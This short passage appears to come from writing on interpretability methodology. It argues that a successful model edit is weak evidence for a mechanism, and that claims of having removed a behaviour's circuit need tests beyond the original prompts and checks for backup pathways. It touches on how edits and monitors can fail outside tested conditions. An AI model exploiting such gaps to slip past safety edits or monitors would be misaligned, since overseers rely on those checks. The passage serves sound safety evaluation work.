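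A successful edit is weak evidence for an explanation, since an intervention can change an answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. This matters when someone uses a claim about the mechanism to justify trusting an edit or a monitor outside the conditions they tested. If developers say that a model can no longer give certain advice because they removed the circuit for it, tests on the original prompts are not enough. They also need evidence that the model uses that circuit on other prompts, and that no backup takes over after its removal.
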